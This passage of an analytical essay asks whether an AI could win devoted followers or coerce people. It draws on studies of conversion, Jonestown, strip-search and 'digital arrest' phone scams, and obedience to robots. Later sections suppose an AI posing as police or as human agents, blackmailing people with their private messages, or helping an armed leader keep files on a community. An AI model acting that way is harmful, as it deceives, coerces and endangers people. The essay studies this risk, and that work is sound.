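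### Gatherings through a screen

Collins thinks co-presence matters because it makes the other three ingredients easier to achieve. People who are together can see what others are looking at and tell what they feel from their faces or tone of voice. Collins therefore asks whether technology could supply the same cues, and the evidence he reviews is mixed.

Collins once took part in a two-day conference call that replaced a professional association's board meeting. When someone announced that the association had won a large grant, nobody reacted. People time their applause by watching others, and nobody wants to clap alone. Eighteen of the 20 board members later told him they had disliked the call. A court administrator Collins interviewed during the pandemic got good reports of online sessions for about ten people, but struggled to start a discussion in larger ones. Rich Ling's research on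 mobile phones (2008) found that calls create some solidarity, though less than meeting in person.

Distance also weakens the pressure to conform. Some pupils in online classes arranged to switch off their cameras at the same moment. Collins cites this as a loss of the respect that people show in person. But the pupils had organised this online, so distance had weakened the teacher's authority over them without ending their loyalty to each other.

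A football match in Tunisia in March 2013 is a better sign of what technology can do. The authorities had banned spectators because of political tension, so fans used an app that played recorded cheering through loudspeakers in the stadium. The cheering got louder as more people tapped their phones and as they tapped faster. The fans were very enthusiastic, which Collins attributes to feedback, since each fan could hear the crowd respond to what they did. He accepts that remote technology could create the solidarity of a gathering if it reproduced such details.

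Solidarity can also come from a shared threat. In early April 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, Collins noticed that almost everyone he passed on his walks waved or called out a greeting, although masks hid their faces. He estimated that fewer than one in five had done so before. The habit was fading within a month. He had seen a similar pattern after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when displays of American flags peaked within two weeks and held for about three months before declining. These are one observer's counts, but they suggest that solidarity against a common enemy can form quickly among strangers and start to fade within months.

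Collins thinks that requires people to keep meeting. He predicted that religious belief would fall drastically after one to two years without gatherings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults attending services at least monthly fell only from 33% in 2019 to 30% in 2022. These surveys are a weak test because they measured attendance rather than belief, and many congregations streamed their services or reopened well before two years had passed.

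Other sociologists think the theory underrates online life. *Beyond Bodily Co-Presence* argues that researchers who began by studying face-to-face encounters tend to treat online interaction as a weak substitute. To reassess Collins's theory, the study followed six players of the online game World of Warcraft for two months. Studying six keen players can show how an online ritual works, but not whether it binds people as tightly as a weekly congregation does.

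### Moving in time

Rhythm is the easiest of Collins's ingredients to isolate in an experiment. In 2009 the researchers Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath had students walk around a campus in groups of three, either in step or at their own pace. The students then played a game that paid everyone best if all three chose high numbers, but penalised anyone who chose high when another chose low. Those who had walked in step chose higher numbers. In later experiments, people who sang and moved cups in time with each other also cooperated more than people who heard the music at different speeds.

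Later work has cast doubt on this finding. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) reviewed the research on synchrony and reported that most studies did not adequately prevent experimenters' expectations from influencing the results. Several replications with better controls found no effect. The three researchers also asked people who had not moved in time with anyone to predict what such an experiment would find, and their predictions closely matched the published results. Participants may have cooperated because they sensed that walking in step was supposed to bring them together.

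Even the original experiments measured cooperation among equals in a game, which is very different from obedience to the person leading a march, so they give little reason to think that an AI is harmless because it can't march with people.

### Friends before belief

Studies of recruitment come closer to the harm in question because they follow people who gave up their former lives. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. They disguised the group's name, but Barker identifies it as part of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The researchers observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963. It had 21 American converts by the end of that period, and they collected full histories for 15 of them.

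Lofland and Stark concluded that full conversion required seven conditions. The person had to feel a lasting tension in life, see it as a religious problem, and already be searching among religions for an answer. They then had to meet the group at a turning point, such as failing at college or moving to a new town, form an emotional bond with a member, and have no one close to them outside the group who opposed the conversion. Those six conditions were enough for someone to profess the belief. To put their whole life at the group's disposal, they also needed daily or even hourly contact with committed members.

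People usually became attached to someone in the group before they accepted its beliefs. The group's missionary, whom the researchers call Miss Lee, had moved in with the movement's founder in Korea because she enjoyed his company, though she still disagreed with his message. Her first American convert was one of three housewives. The other two followed, then the husband of one of the three, then his friend from work. A student called Lester still had intellectual doubts weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

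Outside ties could stop a conversion, but most converts had nobody close enough to notice what was happening to them. One newly married student was close to joining, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he tearfully told the group that he was leaving, though he still thought its message was probably true. He didn't lose his belief completely until months later.

Lofland and Stark built the model from the same few converts they used to support it, so it needed testing on other groups. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, found little support for the full set of conditions among American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. But they concluded that conversion was highly improbable without two of the conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact. Rudy (1984), working with Arthur Greil, compared ten case studies and also found only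 these two conditions indispensable.

Lofland and Stark's study is the best evidence that an AI without a group would fail to win devoted followers. They say that intensive contact implies physical proximity. The first five American converts to the group they studied professed its belief for months, but gave the group their money and possessions only after Miss Lee moved into one couple's house, a few dozen yards from the others.

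But the researchers also report that proximity let committed members explain each day's small events as part of a war between good and evil spirits, and steady converts who began to doubt. In 1960 that required living nearby. A chatbot on a phone can interpret someone's day as it happens, at any hour. It is less clear that a chatbot can provide the bond, or what several human friends provide together, such as a home and the prospect of losing everyone at once by leaving. The studies compared converts with more and less human contact, and none included a case of constant contact without human company.

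### Barker's workshop guests

Unlike Lofland and Stark, who mostly traced the lives of people who joined, Barker counted those who did not. In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they gave up the faith. To test this belief, Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011).

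The members never left a guest alone and showered each one with compliments, according to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984). In Liverpool, they told Barker, who was visiting as a researcher, that she had a beautiful nose. Yet 90% of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to the review, 4% of all guests were full-time members after two years.

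| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time member two years later | 40 | 40% |

The guests had already shown interest by agreeing to come. According to a reviewer quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a centre were members two years later. If that is right, the 40 lasting members came from more than 8,000 visitors, and at most about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop. The one-in-200 figure is less reliable than Barker's own, because the same reviewer gives a looser number for those who joined, "fewer than 25%".

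Barker reports that an American study of 104 potential recruits produced very similar results. She later found that a large majority of the first generation of children born into the movement had left it, so even growing up with its rituals and among its members did not reliably keep people in it.

Her figures weaken the idea that a surrounding group makes a persuader irresistible. They are weaker evidence on whether the group was necessary, because she had no comparison with similar guests who met only one person or received only pamphlets. A yield of 4% is also high if a persuader needs only a few devotees. To gain 100 lasting members at that rate, the movement needed 2,500 guests. If, for illustration, a chatbot without a group had a tenth of that rate, it would need 25,000 users as receptive as people who sign up for a religious weekend.

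Barker counted fewer than 150 members of the movement in Britain, so it could surround only a few dozen guests at a time, a limit that a chatbot does not have.

### When the others in the room are machines

A group can also sway people simply by agreeing. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after they had heard a group of actors all choose the same wrong line. Many went along with the actors at least some of the time, even though the right answer was obvious.

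Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Adults went along with a human group but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine followed the robots. They got 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

The robots had bodies and sat at the same table, so a lack of physical presence doesn't explain why they didn't sway adults. One likely explanation is that adults weren't embarrassed to disagree with a machine. This result supports the prediction that several AI speakers would sway a person less than several humans would, at least when people can see the truth for themselves.

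The result does not hold for every task. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, note that one earlier robot version of Asch's test found no significant conformity, while another with a different design did. In one experiment they cite, adding more one-sided AI persuaders made people feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. In others, several virtual agents worked better than one, particularly when people watched the agents persuade each other. Recent work also found that a group of agents increased the social pressure people felt and changed their opinions.

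### A second AI that agrees

Sasaki and Inaba put the additional AI on the listener's side. They recruited 480 people in Japan to chat by text with an AI that argued for better eating habits. For three quarters of them, a second AI named Yuu joined the conversation as another listener and began by raising doubts. In two of the three groups with Yuu, it accepted the argument in the third of five rounds. In the other, it never did. Yuu also had a friendly chat with some participants before the persuasion began.

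Participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the round when Yuu gave in. But judging whether a machine companion adds anything requires comparing these participants with the 120 people who had no second AI. The reported differences imply the following changes on a five-point scale of eating habits and intentions.

| What the second AI did | Attitude change compared with no second AI |
|---|---|
| Had a friendly chat, then accepted the argument | +0.27 |
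| Accepted the argument without a chat beforehand | −0.16 |
| Had a friendly chat, then held out | −0.36 |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. An AI that gave in helped the persuader much more than one that held out, but not clearly more than having no second AI. Its early doubts seem to have weakened the persuader's case, since participants in those rounds were less accepting than people without a second AI. Among people who saw Yuu give in, those who had first had a friendly chat with it changed by 0.43 points more, which fits Lofland and Stark's finding that friendship helps lead people to belief.

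The experiment was short and concerned regular meals, and nobody had to defy a friend or give anything up. It suggests that a persuader gains little from adding a machine that agrees, and that a machine that disagrees can protect the listener. A developer could include a dissenting machine as a safeguard, but an AI that controlled every voice in the conversation would leave it out. Such an AI could also pass its agents off as human, and then the adults' resistance to robots might not help them.

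### Communities around chatbot personas

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began to form groups around characters that had appeared in their chats. Adele Lopez described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based largely on public Reddit posts. A user comes to believe that the chatbot has awakened, names its persona and posts its writings, which are often about spirals and recursion. Some users call themselves and their persona a "dyad". Users also share prompts, called "seeds", meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and some campaign for AI rights. *Rolling Stone* later covered the same groups under the name "spiralism".

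The size of these groups is unknown because one person can post from several accounts, many readers never post, and some posters may be playing a game. The posts also come only from people who found an audience, but some users with no group around them have come to harm after long chats.

In these communities, humans supplied much of the company that the machine lacked. They opened the forums, pasted in what their chatbots had written and answered one another. The shared symbols came from the chatbots. In Collins's theory such symbols come out of a gathering, but many of these users were talking to the same model, so they could arrive with similar words and images before they had met. The converts Lofland and Stark observed made friends in the group and then adopted its beliefs, while these users seem to have bonded with a chatbot first and looked for human company afterwards.

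If that sequence is typical, a person can adopt a strange belief without a human group, and the group may matter more for maintaining it. Forum posts can't establish this because they don't show which users already had friends with similar interests.

Users can also act together on a model's behalf. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users protested online, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Some protesters were grieving for a companion, while others preferred the model as a tool. There is no sign that the model organised the protest. Complaining to a company takes little commitment. Lofland and Stark's converts, by contrast, lived together, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their free time looking for new members, and two of the women had left their husbands and children.

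## Physical force and threats made from a distance

Jim Jones had armed guards at Jonestown, the People's Temple settlement in Guyana, so the deaths there are weaker evidence of how far a persuader can lead others than people often suggest. What he achieved before he could use guards is a better guide to what an AI without them could achieve.

### What Jones achieved by persuasion

Jones founded his first church in Indianapolis in 1954. In 1965 he persuaded about 140 people, half black and half white, to follow him to a part of California that he thought would be safe in a nuclear war. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline*, a profile by the religion scholar Rebecca Moore, membership in California peaked at about 5,000, with 2,000 to 3,000 attending regularly.

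Congressional staff interviewed 62 people in their investigation of the deaths. Their report, *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1979), describes the largest group of members as elderly, mostly black people from the poorest part of San Francisco, who found protection and a sense of family in the Temple. Others were young people from poor neighbourhoods, or graduates from well-off families who admired Jones's work for racial equality. The Temple also provided free child care, medical tests and help with claiming benefits, so Jackson's point that much persuasion is a trade fits this period well.

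In return, Jones had members give up to a quarter of their income and sign over their property. Hundreds lived communally and handed over their whole pay for cramped rooms, shared meals and a small allowance. When the US consul Richard McCoy visited Jonestown in 1978, he concluded that Jones's followers had put heavy pressure on pensioners to give up their benefits, but that the pensioners did so voluntarily. His finding is weak evidence, because the embassy usually told the Temple in advance whom its officials wanted to interview, and Jones rehearsed answers with those people.

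Force already played some part in California. The congregation voted on punishments, including beatings, for members who broke its rules. Jones had followers sign confessions to crimes, then used the confessions against people who left. The House investigators called his methods brainwashing, but that idea is disputed, and Barker's workshop figures are evidence against it. Members could still leave, and several of his closest aides did.

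Jones then moved his followers to Guyana, hurried by a tax investigation and a critical magazine article. The settlement there grew from about 50 people in early 1977 to about 1,000 by the end of the year. The FBI looked into one complaint that he was holding people there against their will and found that the relatives in question had travelled voluntarily.

Jones got about a thousand people, including children, to leave their country for a clearing in the jungle, mostly by persuasion. This shows that a persuader can get most of what he needs for a disaster before he has anyone under guard. It does not show that a distant speaker could have done the same, because Jones did much of his persuading in person, through sermons and staged healings.

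### What rested on isolation and guards

Jonestown had road links to only two villages. Peoples Temple censored residents' mail and restricted their travel. Its *Draft of Reply to Charges by Concerned Relatives* denied that there were guards but admitted that everyone's passports were kept in a central office. Residents worked up to eleven hours a day, six days a week, and Jones often talked over the loudspeakers late into the night. He told them that enemies were coming to torture their children, and few had any way to check. In September 1977 he staged a siege in which men, women and children stood along the edge of the settlement for days with machetes and farm tools. At least six suicide rehearsals followed in 1978.

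Congressman Leo Ryan arrived on 17 November 1978 to find out whether Jones was holding people captive. Jones told him that anyone could leave, and 16 residents, fewer than 2% of the population, asked to go. The others may have wanted to stay or been afraid to ask. Gunmen from the settlement followed Ryan's party to the airstrip and killed him, three journalists and one of the departing members.

That evening 909 people died in Jonestown, including Jones. Of these, 304 were under 18 and could not consent. Dieckman (2006), in *Murder vs. Suicide*, counts at least 162 more who were 65 or older and argues that they were murder victims too, since many depended on others for care. Some old people died in bed, apparently by injection. Excluding both groups leaves about 440 adults who could have made a choice.

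Witnesses and scholars disagree about how many of the people who died at Jonestown were coerced. The case for coercion rests partly on the findings of the Guyanese pathologist who examined the scene. *Rhetoric, Revolution, and Resistance in Jonestown, Guyana* (Moore, 2013) reports that he saw injection marks on the arms of at least 70 adults. In *Murder or Suicide*, a survivor's account, Carter (2006) calculates that 60% of the dead were too young or too old to defend themselves, or received injections. That figure assumes that none of the people with injection marks were elderly. If all of them were, it would be 47%. Carter would also add people who drank the poison because armed guards surrounded them.

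But Odell Rhodes, who escaped during the deaths, said that most people died more or less willingly. On a recording, only one person, Christine Miller, argues at length against the plan, and the crowd shouts her down. Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple quotes the sociologist John R. Hall in *Should the deaths in Jonestown be considered as suicides or murders?* Hall thinks the question will always remain open, but regards the guards as "at least implicit coercion".

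The people who planned the deaths did not rely on persuasion. Moore, whose two sisters took part in the planning, quotes a note in which one of them told Jones that a select group would have to kill most of the residents secretly. Deborah Layton Blakey, who left the settlement in May 1978, swore that there were plans to kill anyone unwilling to die. Barker's account of members being shot as they tried to escape appears to be wrong, because according to Moore, only Jones and Moore's sister Annie died of gunshot wounds in the settlement.

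The guards also took the poison. They were followers Jones had won over like the others, so he got his force by persuading people to use it for him. An AI that has no guards is, in that respect, like Jones when he began. To get guards as he did, it would have to win over followers willing to point guns at their friends.

### An order by radio

Jones also gave an order to people beyond his guards' reach. The same evening, he radioed the Temple's house in Georgetown, Guyana's capital, 150 miles away. According to Drake University's *Sharon Amos*, his coded message called on everyone in Georgetown and San Francisco, perhaps 200 people or more, to kill themselves. Sharon Amos, a trusted member who took the call, killed her three children and herself. About 80 members who had been staying at the house survived.

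Most of the survivors did not refuse the order, so their survival does not show that Jones's influence failed wherever he had no guards. Drake University counts 46 other people in the building and reports that they did not know what was happening. The settlement's basketball team, which was in Georgetown for a tournament, is better evidence that distance weakened Jones. The Daily Herald reports that the players, including his son Stephan, had already refused his order to come back before Ryan's visit.

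Amos's obedience shows that a voice on a radio can be enough to make someone kill. But she had belonged to the Temple for years and knew Jones well, so we can infer little from her death about how people would respond to an order from a stranger.

### The strip-search calls

Between 1994 and 2004, a hoax caller pretending to be a police officer telephoned fast-food restaurants in the United States and got managers and others to follow orders to strip-search people, and in some cases to sexually assault them. The Kentucky Court of Appeals' decision in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009) records more than thirty successful hoaxes at McDonald's restaurants alone.

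In April 2004 the caller accused Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, of theft. The call lasted more than three hours. An assistant manager searched Ogborn, took her clothes and phone, and later left her in an office with the manager's fiancé, who did not work there. He sexually assaulted Ogborn on the caller's instructions.

Some people did not obey. A cook who spoke to the caller told the manager that the situation was unacceptable, but went back to work without getting help. Much later a maintenance worker took the phone, and he and several colleagues realised the call was a fraud.

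The fiancé went to prison. The assistant manager lost her job and accepted a misdemeanour conviction without admitting guilt. A criminal court acquitted the man charged as the caller. In the civil case, a jury ordered McDonald's to pay Ogborn about $6.1 million and the assistant manager $1.1 million. McDonald's lawyers had known about the earlier hoaxes, and the jury found that the company should have warned its staff. The appeals court upheld the verdicts but reduced the assistant manager's punitive damages.

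Unlike the experimenter who left the room in Milgram's study, this caller had never met the people who obeyed him. He had no crowd and no force of his own, and nobody in the restaurant knew his reputation. A persuader can therefore gravely harm an individual without any of these advantages, though this one did need people to believe that he was a human police officer.

The caller also needed people at the scene who had power over the victim. The court pointed out that Ogborn faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the caller's false authority as a police officer. She believed the door was locked, and someone always stood between her and the exit. McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police, so the caller exploited habits of obedience that the company and the police had already built.

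The known cases show that such a call can work, but not how often, because the number of failed calls is unknown. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, a post on a legal blog, describes the caller as trying dozens of restaurants until someone believed him, but gives no count. Thirty successes would be a 10% success rate if he made 300 calls, but 1% if he made 3,000.

### "Digital arrest" in India

In India, fraudsters have used a similar deception on a far larger scale. They pose as police or other officials on video calls and tell people they are under "digital arrest". Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026) reports that victims stay on camera for hours or days. The victims are usually in no physical danger from the callers and could end the call at any time.

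The figures below come from complaints to the Indian authorities. Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 1,935 Cr To Digital Arrest Scams In 2024* reports what a minister told Parliament about 2022 to 2024, and Kuvera's *What is Digital Arrest Scam*, an article from an investment platform, gives totals up to May 2026. The 2025 row is Kuvera's totals minus the other periods. A crore is ten million.

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
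|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,936 crore | ₹157,000 |
| 2025 | about 58,000 | about ₹1,211 crore | ₹208,000 |
| January to May 2026 | 15,215 | ₹481 crore | ₹316,000 |

Losses for 2024 came to about $232 million. Complaints have fallen steeply since then, although the reported figures conflict. ThePrint's *After 465% spike in 2024* cites Home Ministry data showing 86% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024. That would mean about 17,300 cases for the whole year, but the minister had already reported 17,718 for January and February alone. The two figures must measure different things, or the ministry must have revised one.

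An official told ThePrint that public awareness had helped to reduce the frauds, but the authorities had also blocked more than 83,000 WhatsApp accounts, which may explain part of the reduction. The Kentucky court accepted evidence that a warning to restaurant staff would have stopped the hoaxes. If the official and the court are right, this kind of influence is powerful but fragile, because it depends on a false belief that a short notice can correct.

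The average loss kept rising as complaints fell. The fraudsters may have turned to richer targets, or people who lost little may have stopped reporting it. Two victims, an 82-year-old and a former banker aged 78, each lost about ₹23 crore (more than $2 million).

These are counts of complaints, so they leave out people who hung up at once and victims too ashamed to come forward. An MP noted in a question to the minister, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Rise in Instances of Cyber Arrest Scams* (2025), that the national crime records bureau keeps no separate data on these frauds. Here too the number of attempts is missing, so a success rate can't be calculated.

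A distant persuader can take a great deal of money without any means of frightening people. Investment scams, which attract victims with the promise of profit, accounted for more than 75% of the ₹22,495 crore that Indians lost to cybercrime in 2025, according to ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025*. That is at least 13 times the loss from digital arrest, which relies on fear, even on the higher estimate.

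### If the victim knows that the caller is a machine

The American hoaxer and the Indian fraudsters both relied on a claim to hold a human office, the victim's isolation from advice, and fear of force that other people could use. None of the sources describes a caller whom the victim knew to be a machine, so what follows is reasoning rather than evidence.

Being known as a machine would most weaken an AI's claim to hold office, because it couldn't pass itself off as a police officer. It could still claim to speak for the police, and people already pay fines that arrive in automated letters because they believe a real authority sent them. Such a claim becomes more believable as police forces use AI more to deal with the public. Telling people that a caller is a machine would therefore protect them less than telling them that the caller does not work for the police.

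A machine can cut a victim off from advice as a human caller can, and it can stay on the line for days without tiring. But the victim must have a reason not to hang up, which in these cases was fear. Isolation also breaks down easily, as it did in Kentucky once several employees discussed the call.

Whether the victim is still afraid depends on what the machine threatens. Suppose giving in would mean a loss of size *C*, and refusing would raise the chance of a harm of size *H* by *p*. A victim who weighs only these things will give in when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If losing their savings counts as 10 and going to prison as 100, the victim will pay when refusing seems to raise the chance of prison by more than 10 percentage points.

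Learning that the "officer" is a machine might cut that figure from 50 points to 2, and the threat would fail. But if the machine threatens to publish private messages that it does have, knowing that it is a machine gives the victim no reason to doubt that it can. Frightened people do not calculate like this, but it still matters to them whether the speaker can carry out the threat.

### Three kinds of AI threat

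An AI that hides its nature can use every method the human callers used, and its victim would have the same reasons to obey. The hoaxes and frauds are therefore direct precedents, and the argument that AI is unable to persuade as well as humans because people know it is a machine does not apply. A developer could train the model to admit what it is, or telephone companies could label its calls, but these safeguards would not show that AI is inherently unable to make such threats. As with the human callers, a victim who checked with the real police would discover the deception.

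An AI that threatens openly needs leverage, such as a secret, control of the victim's accounts or willing accomplices. Otherwise, the victim has little to fear and can report the AI to its developer, who may be able to shut it down. A human blackmailer risks prison, which gives victims some hope that he will back down. They may have less hope with an AI, which can't go to prison, but they may also doubt that it would carry out its threat. The historical cases can't show which effect is larger, because every blackmailer in them was human.

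The third kind of AI works for a person who can use force, such as the head of a government or a gang. Knowing that it is a machine gives its victims almost no protection, because they are afraid of the people behind it. The House investigators describe a network of informers at Jonestown and a card file on every member, which Jones used to confront people with things they thought nobody had seen. Children informed on their parents, and nobody dared to criticise Jones even to a close friend. An AI could read a community's messages and keep such files for a leader like Jones, with far fewer informers.

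An AI that supplies no force itself can still let a small number of armed people control a larger number of others. Developers judging whether a model is harmless therefore have to consider what it would add to a group that can hurt people, even if the model can't hurt anyone itself. The group's leader might choose to use the AI this way, or the AI might talk the leader into it. In the second case, the AI would need to persuade only the leader, because fear of the leader's guards could make the others obey.

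## Whether a machine can hold a person's authority and credibility

An AI that works for an armed leader borrows the leader's authority. Without such a leader, people would have to obey or believe the AI itself, knowing it is a machine. Psychologists have studied this mostly with robots, which can be physically present but lack a human's social standing. These experiments therefore help separate two advantages that face-to-face persuaders had together.

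### Orders from a robot

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated Milgram's experiment in the milder version that stops at the tenth switch. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20, while the supposed learner sat in an adjacent room. Science in Poland reports that 18 people in each group, or 90%, pressed all ten switches. Those who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and both who defied the robot stopped at the eighth.

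The researchers concluded that it made no difference who gave the orders, but groups of 20 are too small to establish that. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is the share of a group that obeyed and *n* is its size. With 0.9 and 20 for both groups, this comes to 0.186. People's true rate of obedience to the robot could therefore be almost 19 points lower than to the professor. The formula is unreliable for small groups with rates near 100%, and a method better suited to them widens the margin to about 21 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a study would need about 200 people in each group.

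The experiment is better evidence that a robot can command obedience at all. Taken alone, the finding that 18 out of 20 participants obeyed suggests a true rate of at least about 70% among people who believed they were hurting someone.

The robot had human backing, however. It followed the psychologists' script and acted as the experimenter in a university study. Participants may have been obeying the university and assuming that responsible people had approved the procedure. An AI with an official role in a company or government would have similar backing, unlike one that sent orders to strangers.

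### Dull work under a robot's supervision

In 2025, three of the same psychologists and a colleague, Magda Franjo, published another test, using a boring task instead of a cruel one. According to SWPS University, participants had to change the extensions of computer files one by one, supervised by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on.

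| Supervisor | Obeyed | Average time per file | Average number of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75% | 23 seconds | 355 |
| Robot | 63% | 82 seconds | 224 |

The university's account gives no sample size. A 12-point gap could be distinguished from chance only with about 110 or more people in each group. The times are also hard to reconcile with the file counts, because people who took 3.6 times as long per file should have finished 72% fewer files in the same time, not 37% fewer. A few very slow participants may have raised the average time per file.

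Researchers at the University of Manitoba gave people ever larger batches of files to work through for up to 80 minutes. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young) reports that about half of people kept going under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. In a 2016 follow-up, 86% obeyed a human experimenter and 46% obeyed a small humanoid robot. Haring and colleagues (2019) had people search blurry radar images for targets, and participants persisted for an average of 27.6 minutes with a human coach but about 10 minutes with a robot.

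A robot did as well as a professor at getting people to give shocks, but worse at getting them to rename files. This may be partly because the shock experiment was too small, and obedience in it too high, to reveal a difference. But the tasks also differ, because someone who wants to stop giving shocks has to refuse, while someone renaming files can just slow down. Participants in the earlier file experiments said they felt committed to the human experimenter, but they did not feel the same obligation to the robot.

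If that explanation is right, a machine's lack of standing would matter most for long, tiring work that nobody can check closely, which is the kind a movement depends on from its members. It would matter less for persuading an accomplice to copy one file, because that does not take the same commitment.

Claiming a high rank may not help a machine either. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, a University of Toronto paper, describes an experiment in which a robot tried to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Controlling someone's pay usually gives a human boss more influence. People may resent that power more in a machine, which would make an AI better suited to advising than to commanding.

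### Whether a body helps a machine

Comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen tests the effect of presence without changing the speaker. *The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in person than on video or as animated characters. The survey counted how many effects went in each direction but did not combine their sizes, so it does not show how large the advantage is.

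*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, one of the best-known experiments, suggests that a robot's physical presence matters more when its request is odd. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow an odd request, such as throwing a book into a bin, if the robot was in the room. Similarly, a human experimenter's presence made a larger difference to severe orders than to mild ones.

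A machine on a screen can still get people to follow uncomfortable instructions. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) gave 60 women in Germany up to 18 increasingly uncomfortable instructions under the pretence of testing creativity. Half of the women were instructed by a computer-generated woman and half by a real one, both on video. Participants were told to gallop like a horse, throw a coffee cup on the floor, say something insulting and, finally, pocket a pen on their way out. About 45% followed every instruction, and the researchers found no difference between the two instructors. With 30 women in each group, the study could have missed a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points.

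Both instructors appeared on a screen, so the human one did not have the advantage of being in the room. But a human experimenter welcomed the women to the laboratory and explained the session, so, as with the Polish robot, it is hard to tell how much of the authority came from the instructor and how much from the people who had set up the study.

The shape of a machine's body seems to matter less than one might expect. The Manitoba researchers also tried a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner and a machine that looked like a computer server, with lights and sounds but no face. In the 2016 experiment, 38% obeyed the disc and 50% obeyed the server, compared with 46% for the humanoid. These samples were small too, but the results give no sign that people obeyed the humanoid because it looked human.

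Physical presence may add less to a robot's persuasiveness than to a person's. In *Too good to be true* (2024), people in New Zealand looked at pictures and imagined that someone was offering them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars attached. They were more likely to accept from a human who was physically present than from one on a screen, but a robot's physical presence made no difference. Adding the money made people suspect a hidden catch, whether the offer came from a human or a robot. This counts against the idea that people see machines as having no motives of their own, though imagined offers are weak evidence of how people respond to real ones.

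Most of these robots recited set phrases or had a hidden human operator, so they are an outdated guide to current systems. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) used a robot that held conversations using generative AI. The robot tried to persuade people to change how they had divided up resources and succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts. The pilot study did not compare the robot with a human persuader or a screen version, but it does show that people may misjudge what sways them. One of the two participants who found the robot entirely unpersuasive said it felt "too robot-like".

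### Why a costly act is evidence of belief

Obedience can rest on an office that someone else has conferred, but belief in a prophet or a revolutionary seems to need something more personal. The most developed account of this comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who proposed in 2009 that people learn beliefs most readily from those who perform credibility-enhancing displays, acts that require sacrifice and so show that a speaker believes what he or she says.

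In the usual example, anyone can say that a blue mushroom is safe to eat, including someone who wants to poison a rival. But a person who thought it was poisonous would be very unlikely to eat it, so eating it is good evidence of sincerity. Henrich's theory explains why religions have so many apparently wasteful practices. A priest is unlikely to give up marriage for a god he doesn't believe in, so his celibacy helps to convince other people that he does believe.

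Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or lying. If a sincere speaker would perform some act with probability *S* and a liar with probability *L*, a listener who sees the act should put the probability that the speaker is sincere at *S* / (*S* + *L*). The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this reasoning.

| Act | If sincere | If lying | Listener's confidence afterwards |
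|---|---|---|---|
| Says the mushroom is safe | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Eats it, and poison would kill the speaker | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Eats it, and poison could not hurt the speaker | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The last row shows the problem for machines. Swallowing the mushroom would not show whether a robot was telling the truth, because a lying robot could do it just as easily. The same is true of a chatbot that announces a fast.

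This argument has limits. A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere but not that they are right, and a record of good advice can earn trust without one. The last row also depends on what the listener believes the speaker could lose. If a person thinks a chatbot has feelings and fears deletion, its willingness to risk deletion could work as a credibility-enhancing display even if it has nothing to lose. The ChatGPT users who believed their personas had awakened may be such an audience.

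The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Surveys have found that adults are more religious if they grew up around people who practised what they preached, and that people who saw fewer such examples are more likely to leave their religion. But children with devout parents also face more pressure to stay religious, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the example. Robot preachers offered a way to test the theory, because a robot can deliver the same sermon as a priest without having made any sacrifice for its message.

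### Robot preachers

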